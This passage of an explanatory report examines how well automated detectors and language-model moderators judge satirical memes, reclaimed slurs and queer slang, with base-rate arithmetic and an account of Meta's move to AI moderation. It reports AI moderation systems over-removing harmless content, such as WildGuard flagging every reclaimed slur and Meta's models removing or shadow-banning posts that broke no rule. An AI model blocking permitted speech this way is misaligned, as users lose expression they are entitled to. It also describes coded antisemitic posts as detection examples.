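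The models may have reacted to hostile words in the posts without relating them to the meme. Xing and colleagues did not label satire, so the extra context could still have helped with satirical memes. But just adding more text to the prompt is not a reliable remedy.

The survey *Computational Humor with Multimodal LLMs* (2026) suggests asking whether a meme criticises or promotes a harmful stance. This is the right question for satire, but a detector would need to be trained and tested on it. A good test would use pairs of memes that repeat the same hateful claim, one mocking it and one endorsing it, and count how often the detector classified both correctly. When the image doesn't show a meme's stance, the test would also have to include the account that posted it and the conversation around it.

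Such a test would be hard to label. The Oversight Board had 23 public comments and commissioned research on the "two buttons" meme, and its members still disagreed about what the user meant. If researchers kept only the memes that every annotator agreed on, they would leave out much of the satire that platforms are most likely to remove by mistake.

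## Can a detector recognise reclaimed slurs?

A reclaimed slur is a hateful word that the people it targets use for themselves in pride or solidarity. Lesbians who hold a Dyke March, for example, have reclaimed a word that others used to insult them. The same word is still an insult when a passer-by shouts it at the marchers.

The meaning of a reclaimed slur depends on who uses it, to whom and why. A gay man may use a slur with his friends but object when a colleague uses it, and a friend can also use it to hurt him. A detector usually receives none of this context, so it has to infer the meaning from the post alone.

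The philosopher Robin Jeshion distinguishes two kinds of reclamation. In pride reclamation, a group turns the slur into an acceptable name for itself, as happened with "queer". In insular reclamation, as with the n-word, members use the word among themselves as a sign of closeness, but it remains unacceptable from outsiders. A detector could learn that "queer" is usually harmless, but no simple rule like that would work for the n-word.

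Kiela and colleagues removed memes with slurs before building Hateful Memes, the best-known meme dataset, so a good score on it is no evidence that a detector can recognise reclaimed slurs. PrideMM, a dataset of memes about the Pride movement, has no separate label for them. The studies below test detectors only on text, so they show how well detectors interpret the words but not how much a picture would help or mislead them.

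### Do members of the same group agree?

*IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* uses 300 English texts, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word (used against Black people), the f-word (against gay men) and the b-word (against women). About half came from Twitter. Another 141 came from DynaHate, a collection of sentences people wrote to trick hate speech detectors, so not all of the texts are ordinary posts.

Twenty-one people labelled the texts, and at least five members of the group concerned judged each one. The researchers recruited them through networks for Black, queer and female AI researchers and deliberately gave them no training. The annotators decided whether the slur was derogatory and what kind of reclamation it showed, if any. They also decided whether a moderation system should report the text as hate speech, first if the author belonged to the group and then if the author did not.

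The table shows their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha.

| Question | f-word | b-word | n-word |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Is the slur derogatory? | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Is it pride reclamation, insular reclamation or neither? | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Report it if the author is a member? | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Report it if the author is an outsider? | 0.24 | 0.25 | −0.06 |

These values are very low. As with the AnimalFarm images, the −0.06 may only reflect one-sided answers, because most annotators may have wanted to report an outsider who used the n-word. But agreement on reclamation stayed low even when the researchers merged the two kinds into a single "reclaimed" label, with an alpha of only 0.10 for the f-word, 0.21 for the b-word and −0.03 for the n-word.

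Interviews with seven of the annotators suggest some reasons. One trans person did not reclaim the f-word because they saw it as belonging to gay men who are not trans. Another interviewee distinguished the n-word ending in "-a", which Black people more commonly reclaim, from the form ending in "-er", which more strongly signals malice.

The researchers then compared the annotators' answers with scores from Perspective, a Google service that rates how likely a comment is to be abusive. For each text, they took the difference between Perspective's "identity attack" score and the share of annotators who would report it. For the n-word, the average difference was 0.14 when annotators imagined an author from outside the group and 0.42 when they imagined a member of the group. Perspective receives only the text, so it must give both authors the same score. No text with the n-word scored below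 0.40.

The pattern was different for the other slurs. For the f-word, the two differences were almost equal (0.30 and 0.31), and for the b-word, Perspective was slightly closer to the annotators when they imagined a member of the group. Some of Perspective's errors had nothing to do with reclamation. One text used "fags" in the British sense of cigarettes, saying it was insanity to smoke 20 at once. Perspective's score for it was 0.70 higher than the share of annotators who would have reported it if it came from a member of the group.

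### Eight newer systems on the same texts

Google is retiring Perspective, and platforms are turning to language models that apply a written policy. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight such systems on the IYKYK texts. Four were general-purpose models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and WildLlama. The other four were built for moderation: OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Meta's LlamaGuard 3, Google's ShieldGemma and the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard.

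The correct label for each text, "reclaimed" or "derogatory", was the one most annotators chose. About 59% of the texts were labelled "reclaimed", so a system that always gave that answer would be about 59% accurate. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation did better, and only with a prompt that defined the two labels. Over all three slurs, Cohen's kappa between each system and the annotators was between −0.10 and 0.30.

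Systems built for moderation were not consistently better or worse than general-purpose ones. WildGuard did worst, flagging every reclaimed text as harmful. It was designed to judge requests to chatbots, so this result is a poor measure of how well it does that, but a platform that used it to moderate posts would remove all reclaimed slurs. LlamaGuard 3's policy prohibits content that demeans people because of characteristics such as race. A fair reading of that rule would allow a slur used in pride, yet the system flagged reclaimed uses of the n-word and f-word at high rates.

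Results were best for the b-word and worst for the n-word, for which Llama 3.1 had a kappa of 0.04 and every other system had a kappa of zero or below. The models' explanations mentioned LGBTQ people when discussing the f-word and women when discussing the b-word. For the n-word, they referred vaguely to "communities" and "empowerment", and rarely mentioned Black people unless the prompt raised the question of group membership. Chance and Chang argue that these failures place a disproportionate burden on Black users.

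The kappa values are weaker evidence for this than they look. The annotators agreed no better than chance on whether the n-word was reclaimed, so six other people could have given a different majority answer for many of these texts. Even an excellent detector would score close to zero against such labels. The Perspective scores are better evidence of a disparity, because every text with the n-word scored at least 0.40, regardless of how anyone labelled it.

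All eight systems are older than the leading models of late 2026, which may do better. But the test's labels would still have the same problem, so a newer model's low score on the n-word would also be hard to interpret.

### What the definitions changed

Chance and Chang gave most of the systems two prompts. In the first, they asked only whether the slur was reclaimed or derogatory. In the second, they defined reclaimed use as an expression of "pride, camaraderie, or in-group identity", and derogatory use as disparaging someone or expressing a low opinion of them.

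The definitions changed the models' explanations. Words such as "camaraderie" and "pride" became common, and explanations for different slurs became more alike. "Reclamatory", a word that appeared only in the second prompt, became the most characteristic term in explanations of why the n-word was derogatory. Without the definitions, the explanations more often mentioned details of the text, such as emojis and hashtags.

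Definitions improved the decisions of GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation, Gemma 2 and ShieldGemma, but worsened those of Llama 3.1 and WildLlama. Chance and Chang conclude that definitions change how models justify their decisions more than the decisions themselves.

Even an improved score can be misleading, as with ShieldGemma, which estimates the probability that a text breaks a written policy. When Chance and Chang added a sentence to the policy saying that reclaimed language was allowed, ShieldGemma's F1 for reclaimed texts rose from 0.45 to 0.64, the largest gain in the study. But the probability fell for both kinds of text, by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed ones and 0.06 for derogatory ones. For the n-word, the falls were almost equal (0.15 and 0.13). ShieldGemma had mostly become more lenient, which helps on a test where most texts are reclaimed and answering "reclaimed" every time would give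 an F1 of 0.74.

Besides changing the definitions, the second prompt for the general-purpose models told them to assume that the author belonged to the group, as the annotators had done when they labelled reclamation. The first prompt lacked this instruction, so the models' task differed from the annotators'. Some of the improvement may have come from the instruction, and testing a prompt with the instruction but no definitions would show how much.

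### Queer slang and older models

Detectors also flag harmless slang that contains no slur. *SLAyiNG* (Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2025) collected 3,405 sentences with queer slang from Reddit, podcasts, and film and television subtitles, all of which annotators had judged harmless. One classifier, which developers use to filter training data for language models, flagged 7.8% of them as toxic. Another, trained to find implicit hate speech, flagged 31.2%.

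Reclaimed slurs got some of the highest toxicity scores, but so did phrases such as "throw shade" (to insult someone subtly) and "drag family". Many of the affected terms come from Black and Latino drag communities. The classifiers may also have missed new meanings of old words. "Cunty", for example, is a compliment in queer slang, often about someone's femininity. Both classifiers are small. The gap between their error rates shows that the rate depends heavily on the choice of detector.

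Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) looked at slurs alone in an earlier study, *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*. They made templates from 109 tweets by people who listed non-binary pronouns in their profiles, removing the slur from each and filling the gap with different slurs. Six transgender and non-binary annotators judged 15.5% of the resulting posts harmful if the author belonged to the group the slur targets, and 82.4% if the author was an outsider.

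The language models in the study, GPT-3.5, LLaMA 2 and Mistral, are long out of date. Without information about the author, GPT-3.5 flagged 97% of the posts that would be harmful if a member of the group wrote them, but only 18% of the posts it flagged were harmful. The models' scores also depended more on which slur a post contained, which explained at least 19% of the variation in their scores, compared with at most 5% in the annotators' judgements.

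Dorn and colleagues emphasise the results for 464 posts whose wording made it clear that the author belonged to the group, for example by calling it "us". No model scored an F1 above 0.24 on these. F1 is a poor measure here, because the published recall figures imply that only about 15 of the posts were harmful, so even a few false positives would lower the score a lot. But by the same calculation, GPT-3.5 flagged more than half of the harmless posts.

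These error rates are probably higher than they would be for ordinary posts, because Dorn and colleagues chose tweets that another classifier rated as highly toxic. That choice affects the annotators' judgements less, because they judged the same posts with two different authors in mind.

### Reclaimed slurs in three languages

MultiPRIDE, a competition held in early 2026 with nineteen teams, tested whether detectors could learn to recognise reclaimed terms from labelled examples. *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, 2026) describes the dataset of 4,983 social media posts with terms related to LGBTQ+ people. Five native speakers judged whether the term in each post was reclaimed, and the majority view became the label.

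| Language | Share of posts reclaimed | Krippendorff's alpha | Best macro F1 from the text alone | Macro F1 from always answering "not reclaimed" |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Italian | 19% | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Spanish | 15% | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| English | 9% | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.48 |

The last column is calculated from the share of reclaimed posts. The detectors did best in the language where annotators agreed most and worst where they agreed least. The Italian data also had the most reclaimed examples to learn from.

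Some of the high Italian score may come from recognising particular words. In the test set, every post with "forcio", a scrambled spelling of the slur "frocio", was reclaimed. Only 5 of the 456 uses of "trans" were reclaimed, and "trans" is not normally a slur. A detector could label almost all of these posts correctly from these two words alone, without understanding why anyone wrote them.

Ferrando and colleagues warn of a similar problem with how they found the posts. To increase the chance of finding reclaimed terms, they searched for words associated with pride and belonging, such as "pride" and "rainbow". A detector may have learned to rely on these words, in which case it would fail to recognise a reclaimed slur in a joke between friends that doesn't include them.

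Most teams fine-tuned small language models. The best English entry instead used a large language model, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku, and gave it information about reclaimed terms. English was the only language in which a large language model won.

### Should a detector know who is speaking?

Dorn and colleagues' annotators judged posts very differently depending on the author's identity, so the researchers tried telling the models whether the author was a member of the group. For posts by members, GPT-3.5's F1 on harmful posts rose from about 0.30 to 0.39, while LLaMA 2's hardly changed. Adding four worked examples with explanations raised GPT-3.5's score to 0.47 and LLaMA 2's to 0.53, but didn't help Mistral. Even in the best case, 60% of the flagged posts were harmless.

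The models in that experiment received the correct identity, but a platform would usually have to infer it, perhaps from the user's biography. MultiPRIDE tested this in Italian and Spanish, and adding biographies lowered macro F1 in 15 of 24 comparisons. The largest gain was 0.03 and the largest loss was 0.15. Many biographies contained only remarks such as "Music lover", which gave the detector no information about the author's relationship to the slur.

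Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026), in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, tried to infer identity more directly. They used a language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, to classify whether each tweet and its author's biography suggested that the author belonged to the LGBTQ+ community or supported it. They then trained one model on these guesses and combined it with another for detecting reclaimed slurs. In their own tests, the combination did no better than a single model without the guesses. Its average macro F1 was 0.88 in Italian and 0.64 in Spanish, compared with 0.90 and 0.67 for the single model, and neither difference was statistically significant.

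Identity is only a rough clue to whether a slur is reclaimed. DeepSeek labelled about 40% of the authors as affiliated with the community, but only 19% of the Italian posts and 15% of the Spanish ones contained a reclaimed term. People also find it hard to infer identity from a short text. When volunteers judged whether the writers of sentences in SLAyiNG belonged to the group, their agreement with the main annotator was only 0.22 on a coefficient similar to kappa.

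This small or absent gain comes with a serious privacy risk. A platform that inferred sexual orientation would create a record that could endanger users if it leaked or a hostile government demanded it. The IYKYK researchers oppose predicting authors' identity because it supports surveillance. Tedeschini and Fasulo acknowledge problems of privacy, consent and stereotyping, and say they used the guesses only for training. But their finished detector runs each new author's biography through a model trained to pick up signs of LGBTQ+ affiliation.

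Platforms could ask users to state their identity instead of guessing it, but people who wanted to harass others could lie to protect their posts from removal, for example by putting a rainbow flag in their biography. Honest users would have to come out publicly, or at least to the platform, to get the same protection. None of these studies tested how false claims would affect a detector.

Even a true claim of group membership would not settle whether a post is harmful. Dorn and colleagues' annotators considered some posts harmful even from a member of the group, especially when the author used the slur to label somebody else. The IYKYK annotators also disagreed about what members should be allowed to say, so a platform would still have to choose whose view to follow. On this evidence, inferring users' identity is not worth the intrusion. Clues that users put in the post, or explanations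 they give on appeal, are a better basis for a decision.

### What could a picture add?

A meme's picture can supply some of those clues. The caption "the dykes are here" could appear on a photograph of friends laughing under a Dyke March banner, or on one of two women on a bus, apparently photographed without their knowledge. The first meme is probably affectionate, and the second looks like harassment.

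Reposting complicates this, as it does for satire, because the person who posts a meme often didn't make it. A detector given the maker's identity still could not determine whether a later user was mocking the marchers.

The closest evidence about images comes from Meta's moderation decisions, which are not tests of a detector. *Reclaimed Term in Drag Performance* (2025) explains that Meta allows slurs used "self-referentially or in an empowering way". But Meta had wrongly removed a video in which a drag performer called themselves a "faggy martyr", even though both the performance and the caption pointed to a reclaimed use.

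Moderators may also see too little of a post. The Oversight Board's *Reclaimed Slurs Removal Shows Errors in Instagram Carousel Moderation* concerns eight images of text that together formed a poem criticising Argentina's government. Meta removed the post after moderators assessed only one image, which contained slurs. The Board considered it "virtually impossible" for moderators to recognise the permitted use without the other images, and recommended showing them the whole series. A detector that judges each image separately would have the same problem. Meta's *Post Honoring Lesbian Relationships* (2026) concerns a similar Brazilian post, in which two images contained a reclaimed slur and another described how people used to call long relationships between women "very close friendships".

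More context does not always lead moderators to agree. The Oversight Board's *Reclaiming Arabic words* (2022) concerns an Instagram account about queer life in Arabic culture, which had posted pictures of words used against effeminate men. According to the copy of the decision in CYRILLA, moderators who were all fluent in Arabic removed the post, restored it on appeal, removed it again after another report and then rejected a second appeal. The Board decided that the post should have stayed up.

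A proper test on memes would need both reclaimed and derogatory uses of several slurs. Researchers should not collect these memes by searching for words such as "pride" or by taking whatever an existing classifier rates as toxic, because both methods affect which errors the test can find. Some memes should be paired so that they have the same caption but different pictures, like the two photographs above. Testing a detector on the caption alone, then with the picture, and then with the surrounding post as well would show what each contributes.

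Several members of the targeted group would have to label each meme, once assuming that a member posted it and once assuming that an outsider did. Soft labels would preserve their disagreement. The test should also include slurs that never appear in the training data, to check that the detector has learned more than which words people usually reclaim.

For each slur, the results should give the share of reclaimed memes that the detector flags and the share of derogatory ones that it misses. Both estimates need a fairly large sample. If a detector flagged half of 100 reclaimed memes, its true rate could plausibly be ten percentage points higher or lower. Halving that uncertainty would take about 400 reclaimed memes for each slur, more than all the texts in IYKYK.

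## What do detection errors mean on a large platform?

Half of the memes in the original Hateful Memes test are hateful. On a platform, hateful memes are a small minority, so the same detector makes a very different mix of mistakes.

Suppose people post 1 million memes in a day, and 1% of them (10,000) are hateful. A detector flags 80% of the hateful memes (its recall) and 20% of the harmless ones (its false positive rate). On a test set with equal numbers of hateful and harmless memes, 80% of its flags would be right. On the platform, it flags 8,000 hateful memes and 198,000 of the 990,000 harmless ones, so only about 4% of its flags are right.

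The detector is no worse than before, but it now meets 99 harmless memes for every hateful one. If h is the share of memes that are hateful, then:

precision = (recall × h) / (recall × h + false positive rate × (1 − h))

The table applies this formula to a detector with 80% recall.

| Share of memes that are hateful | Precision at a 20% false positive rate | Precision at a 1% false positive rate |
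|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 80% | 99% |
| 10% | 31% | 90% |
| 1% | 4% | 45% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 7% |

Accuracy is a misleading measure when hateful memes are rare. If 1% of memes are hateful, the detector with a 1% false positive rate is 98.8% accurate, but more than half of the memes it flags are not hateful. A detector that never flagged anything would score higher, at 99%.

A real detector, built by Kmainasi and colleagues, found 72.9% of the hateful memes in its test and wrongly flagged 12.5% of the harmless ones. At those rates, about 6% of its flags on this platform would be correct. It would probably do somewhat better in practice, because many of the harmless memes in the test are benign confounders, which are harder to classify than most of what people post.

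### Moving the threshold

A platform can reduce false positives by raising the score at which it flags a meme, but it then misses more hateful memes. The next table shows a hypothetical detector at four thresholds. Its scores for hateful and harmless memes follow two bell curves of the same width, and its AUROC is about 0.88, close to the best published results.

| Threshold | Hateful memes flagged, of 10,000 | Harmless memes flagged, of 990,000 | Precision |
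|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Low | 8,000 | 198,000 | 4% |
| Medium | 5,200 | 49,500 | 10% |
| High | 2,600 | 9,900 | 21% |
| Very high | 800 | 990 | 45% |

Raising the threshold alone can bring this detector to 45% precision, but it would then miss 92% of the hateful memes. Keeping 80% recall at a 1% false positive rate would require a much better detector.

The right threshold for removing a meme depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If leaving up a hateful meme does four times as much damage as removing a harmless one, removal makes sense whenever the probability that a meme is hateful is above 1 in 5. Somebody at the platform has to choose this ratio of damages, because no dataset can supply it.

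The probability a detector gives also has to reflect how common hateful memes are on the platform. A detector trained on a balanced dataset may give a meme a score of 0.9, which means odds of 9 to 1 that it is hateful. If only 1% of the platform's memes are hateful, the odds fall to 9 to 99, or a probability of about 8%. A rule such as "remove everything above 0.9" would remove mostly harmless memes unless the platform first corrected the scores.

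### Removal, reduced reach and human review

A platform can send some flagged memes to human moderators instead of removing them all, but at the low threshold the moderators would receive 206,000 memes a day. At 30 seconds each, that is about 1,700 hours of work a day.

Human review also leaves many errors. If moderators correctly judged 90% of both the hateful and the harmless memes flagged, at the low threshold they would remove 7,200 hateful memes and 19,800 harmless ones, so nearly three in four removals would be wrong. At the high threshold, they would remove 2,340 hateful memes and 990 harmless ones, so 70% of removals would be right. This calculation assumes that memes that mislead the detector are no harder than others for people to judge, which is optimistic for satire and reclaimed slurs.

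As a middle option, a platform can leave a meme up but show it to fewer people. Doing this by mistake harms the user who posted the meme less than wrongly removing it would. However, the user may never notice the reduced reach and so never appeal, and a hateful meme can still reach its target.

An average error rate also doesn't show which users the errors affect. Suppose 5,000 of the 990,000 harmless memes contain reclaimed slurs, and the detector wrongly flags 60% of those 5,000. If its overall false positive rate is 1%, memes with reclaimed slurs make up about 0.5% of the harmless memes but about 30% of the false positives.

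### When the rule changes

These calculations assume a fixed definition of hate, but platforms rewrite their rules. In January 2025, Meta renamed its hate speech policy "Hateful Conduct" and narrowed it. It dropped its explicit bans on comparing women with household objects and calling transgender or non-binary people "it", both of which the old policy had listed as dehumanising comparisons. It also began to allow claims that people are mentally ill because of their gender or sexual orientation.

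The ban on comparing protected groups with animals or pathogens stayed in place, so memes that portray Black people as apes or Jews as rats still broke the rules.

This makes some old labels wrong for Meta's purposes. Facebook's annotators labelled memes that equate women with dishwashers as hateful, following the definition at the time. Under the narrower rule, such a meme may be acceptable unless it breaks another part of the policy, and a detector trained on the old label would remove it by mistake. Someone would have to recheck those memes by hand, because the dataset's more detailed labels put comparisons with objects and with animals in the same "dehumanising" category.

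Putting the new policy in a vision-language model's prompt would be quicker than relabelling, but platforms would have to test whether the model's decisions changed as intended. In Chance and Chang's experiments on reclaimed slurs, new definitions changed the models' explanations more than their decisions.

Meta presented the new rules as a return to free expression, arguing that people should be able to say on its platforms what they can say on television or in Congress. It also wanted fewer wrongful removals, and estimated that one or two in ten of its removals, across all kinds of posts, had been mistakes.

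Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech* portrayed Meta's policy changes as Mark Zuckerberg's attempt to win over Donald Trump, who had threatened him with prison. When the Oversight Board published its first 11 decisions after the changes, it asked Meta to assess how the new policies might harm human rights, according to Gizmodo's *Meta’s Oversight Board Is Worried Meta’s New Policies Will Harm Human Rights*. Paolo Carozza, a Board co-chair, told the Washington Examiner, in *Meta oversight board wants company to address ‘human rights impact’*, that the Board did not want to censor content. He reserved removal for speech with a substantial connection to tangible harm.

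Error rates from before and after the change cannot settle this argument, because the rule defines what counts as an error. Removing a dishwasher meme was correct under the old wording and may be a mistake under the new one. Meta could therefore report less missed hate without its moderators or software getting any better.

The Oversight Board and Meta still disagree about how to apply the current rules. In *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, the Board found that a deepfake video contained hate speech against refugees and overturned Meta's decision to leave it up. The Board's *Board to Probe Policies on Migration Commentary in Ukraine Case* (2026) announces another case, about a post on African immigrants filling Ukraine's labour shortage.

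### Meta's move to AI moderation

In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would use more advanced AI systems to enforce its rules over the next few years and rely less on outside moderation companies. It said it would deploy each system only once the system consistently outperformed existing methods, and that its Community Standards would not change as part of the shift. People would keep a key role in the riskiest decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts.

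In the early results listed in the announcement, the systems found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. They also caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. None of the listed results concerns hate speech. Success against scams is also a poor guide to how well the systems judge memes, because a fake web address or sudden account changes are quite different evidence from an ironic caption.

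Language models had already replaced about half of Meta's requests for human review by June 2026, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. Meta planned to raise the share above 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. The *Financial Times* expected the change to save billions of dollars a year, while Meta said its reason was quality.

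In a November statement to the *Guardian*, quoted by Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, Meta said its systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans when enforcing against violating content and found 10% more actual violations. Meta said these figures, which are its main evidence, came from its latest tests, although it had given the *Financial Times* the same figures in June.

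Meta employees gave the *Guardian* a very different account, describing the change as a "mess". They said that the systems often removed posts that broke no rule and struggled with nuance, particularly in languages other than English. Users also found it harder to get a mistake corrected, with far fewer staff left. An insider had told the *Financial Times* that the models removed harmless content or "shadow-banned" it, hiding it from others without telling the user.

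Both accounts cover moderation in general, and neither measures performance on memes. They could both be true, because overall accuracy can improve while accuracy on one kind of decision gets worse. Suppose human reviewers make 900 mistakes about scams and 100 about hate speech, while an AI system makes 720 about scams and 150 about hate speech. The AI system makes 13% fewer mistakes overall but 50% more about hate speech.

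The employees' reports can't show how common the errors are. Staff notice the cases that go wrong, and people whose colleagues are losing their jobs have reason to be critical. But Meta's two percentages don't show what happens to satire, reclaimed slurs or posts in Arabic. To check that, outsiders would need to know the error rate for each rule and language, how many posts were tested and who decided the correct answers.

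According to The Decoder, Meta trains the models on past decisions by human reviewers, so the models could learn mistakes like the one moderators made over the Knin cartoon. Decisions from before January 2025 also reflect the old rules. Tests that used the same kind of decisions as correct answers would miss both problems.

Reports also differ on appeals. 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), a Chinese summary of the *Financial Times* report, says that human reviewers usually handle them. Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reports that wrongly banned users could often appeal only to AI. If the same model, or one with the same training, reviews the appeal, it is likely to repeat the error.

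### The Oversight Board's inquiry

The Oversight Board responded to Meta's plan within days. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, the Board's four co-chairs, welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals, better explanations for users and better moderation in neglected languages. They also warned that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language. They asked Meta to audit the systems regularly and publish its test results, including those for different cultures and conflict zones.

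In October 2026, the Board opened a wider inquiry, which it describes in the Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026). It will produce guidance for all companies that use language models to moderate posts. The Board has early, confidential access to Meta's system, so it may be able to check claims that other outsiders can't. It also asked the public for evidence on several questions, including:

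- how language models compare with older classifiers and human reviewers
- when a system should pass a post to a person
- how well models handle images, video and languages with little training data
- how platforms should explain decisions, handle appeals and audit their systems

CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns against online antisemitism, worries mainly about hate that goes undetected. Its submission describes an AI-generated Instagram video of Hitler dancing in front of Auschwitz, with the text "6 million" and a juice box emoji. "Juice" sounds like "Jews", so the post celebrates the Holocaust without naming its victims. To detect this, a system would have to connect the video, the number and the sound of the word "juice".

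CyberWell also warns that people use jokes and disclaimers as cover. The Jerusalem Post's *CyberWell publishes guidelines to ensure AI safety standards, combat hate* gives an example from the submission, a video that calculates how hard it would be to bake six million pizzas in five years. The calculation repeats a Holocaust deniers' argument, but filters often miss it.

Digital rights groups, writing separately from the inquiry, worry about the opposite problem, over-removal. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (2026) cites the principle that companies should automate removals only with "sufficiently high confidence" in their accuracy. It also says users should have a clear way to get help. *Algorithmic Gatekeepers*, by ECNL, a European organisation that defends civil society, argues that moderation by language models strongly affects human rights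 and the space for public debate.

These groups want different thresholds, but changing the threshold only reduces one kind of error by increasing the other. Flagging every juice box would catch the Auschwitz video, but also many harmless posts showing packed lunches. Only a detector that could recognise the reference could satisfy both sides.

A single threshold may produce both errors at once. Digital Watch's *WS #219 Generative AI Llms in Content Moderation Rights Risks* summarises a June 2025 panel that discussed cases in which platforms removed too many Arabic posts while leaving up hate speech in Hebrew. Lowering the threshold for all languages would cause more wrongful removals in Arabic, and raising it would leave up more hate speech in Hebrew. Meta says its new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, but that figure measures coverage, not accuracy.

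*Can AI reliably detect online hate?* (Vergani, 2026) summarises a review of 56 studies of hate speech detection. Only 30.4% fully addressed implicit hate, and only 35.7% fully reported an analysis of fairness or bias. The review isn't about memes, but a platform that chose a detector from this literature would often have no figures on which users the detector was likely to fail.

### Reasons and appeals in the EU

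The European Union's Digital Services Act gives users some protection against these errors. A platform that removes a post or reduces its reach must normally give the user a clear and specific reason and disclose whether it used automation. Users have at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge, and people who reported a post can complain if it stays up. Large platforms may not decide these complaints by automation alone. Users can also take a dispute to a certified independent body, although its decision does not bind the platform.

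*ChatGPT can you solve the content moderation dilemma* (2024) examines the use of language models for moderation under this law and European human rights rules. Such models can easily write a reason for every removal, but even a fluent explanation isn't always the actual reason the content was removed. ProKDA's explanation, for example, plays no part in its verdict, so a user who received one like it could end up disputing the wrong reason.
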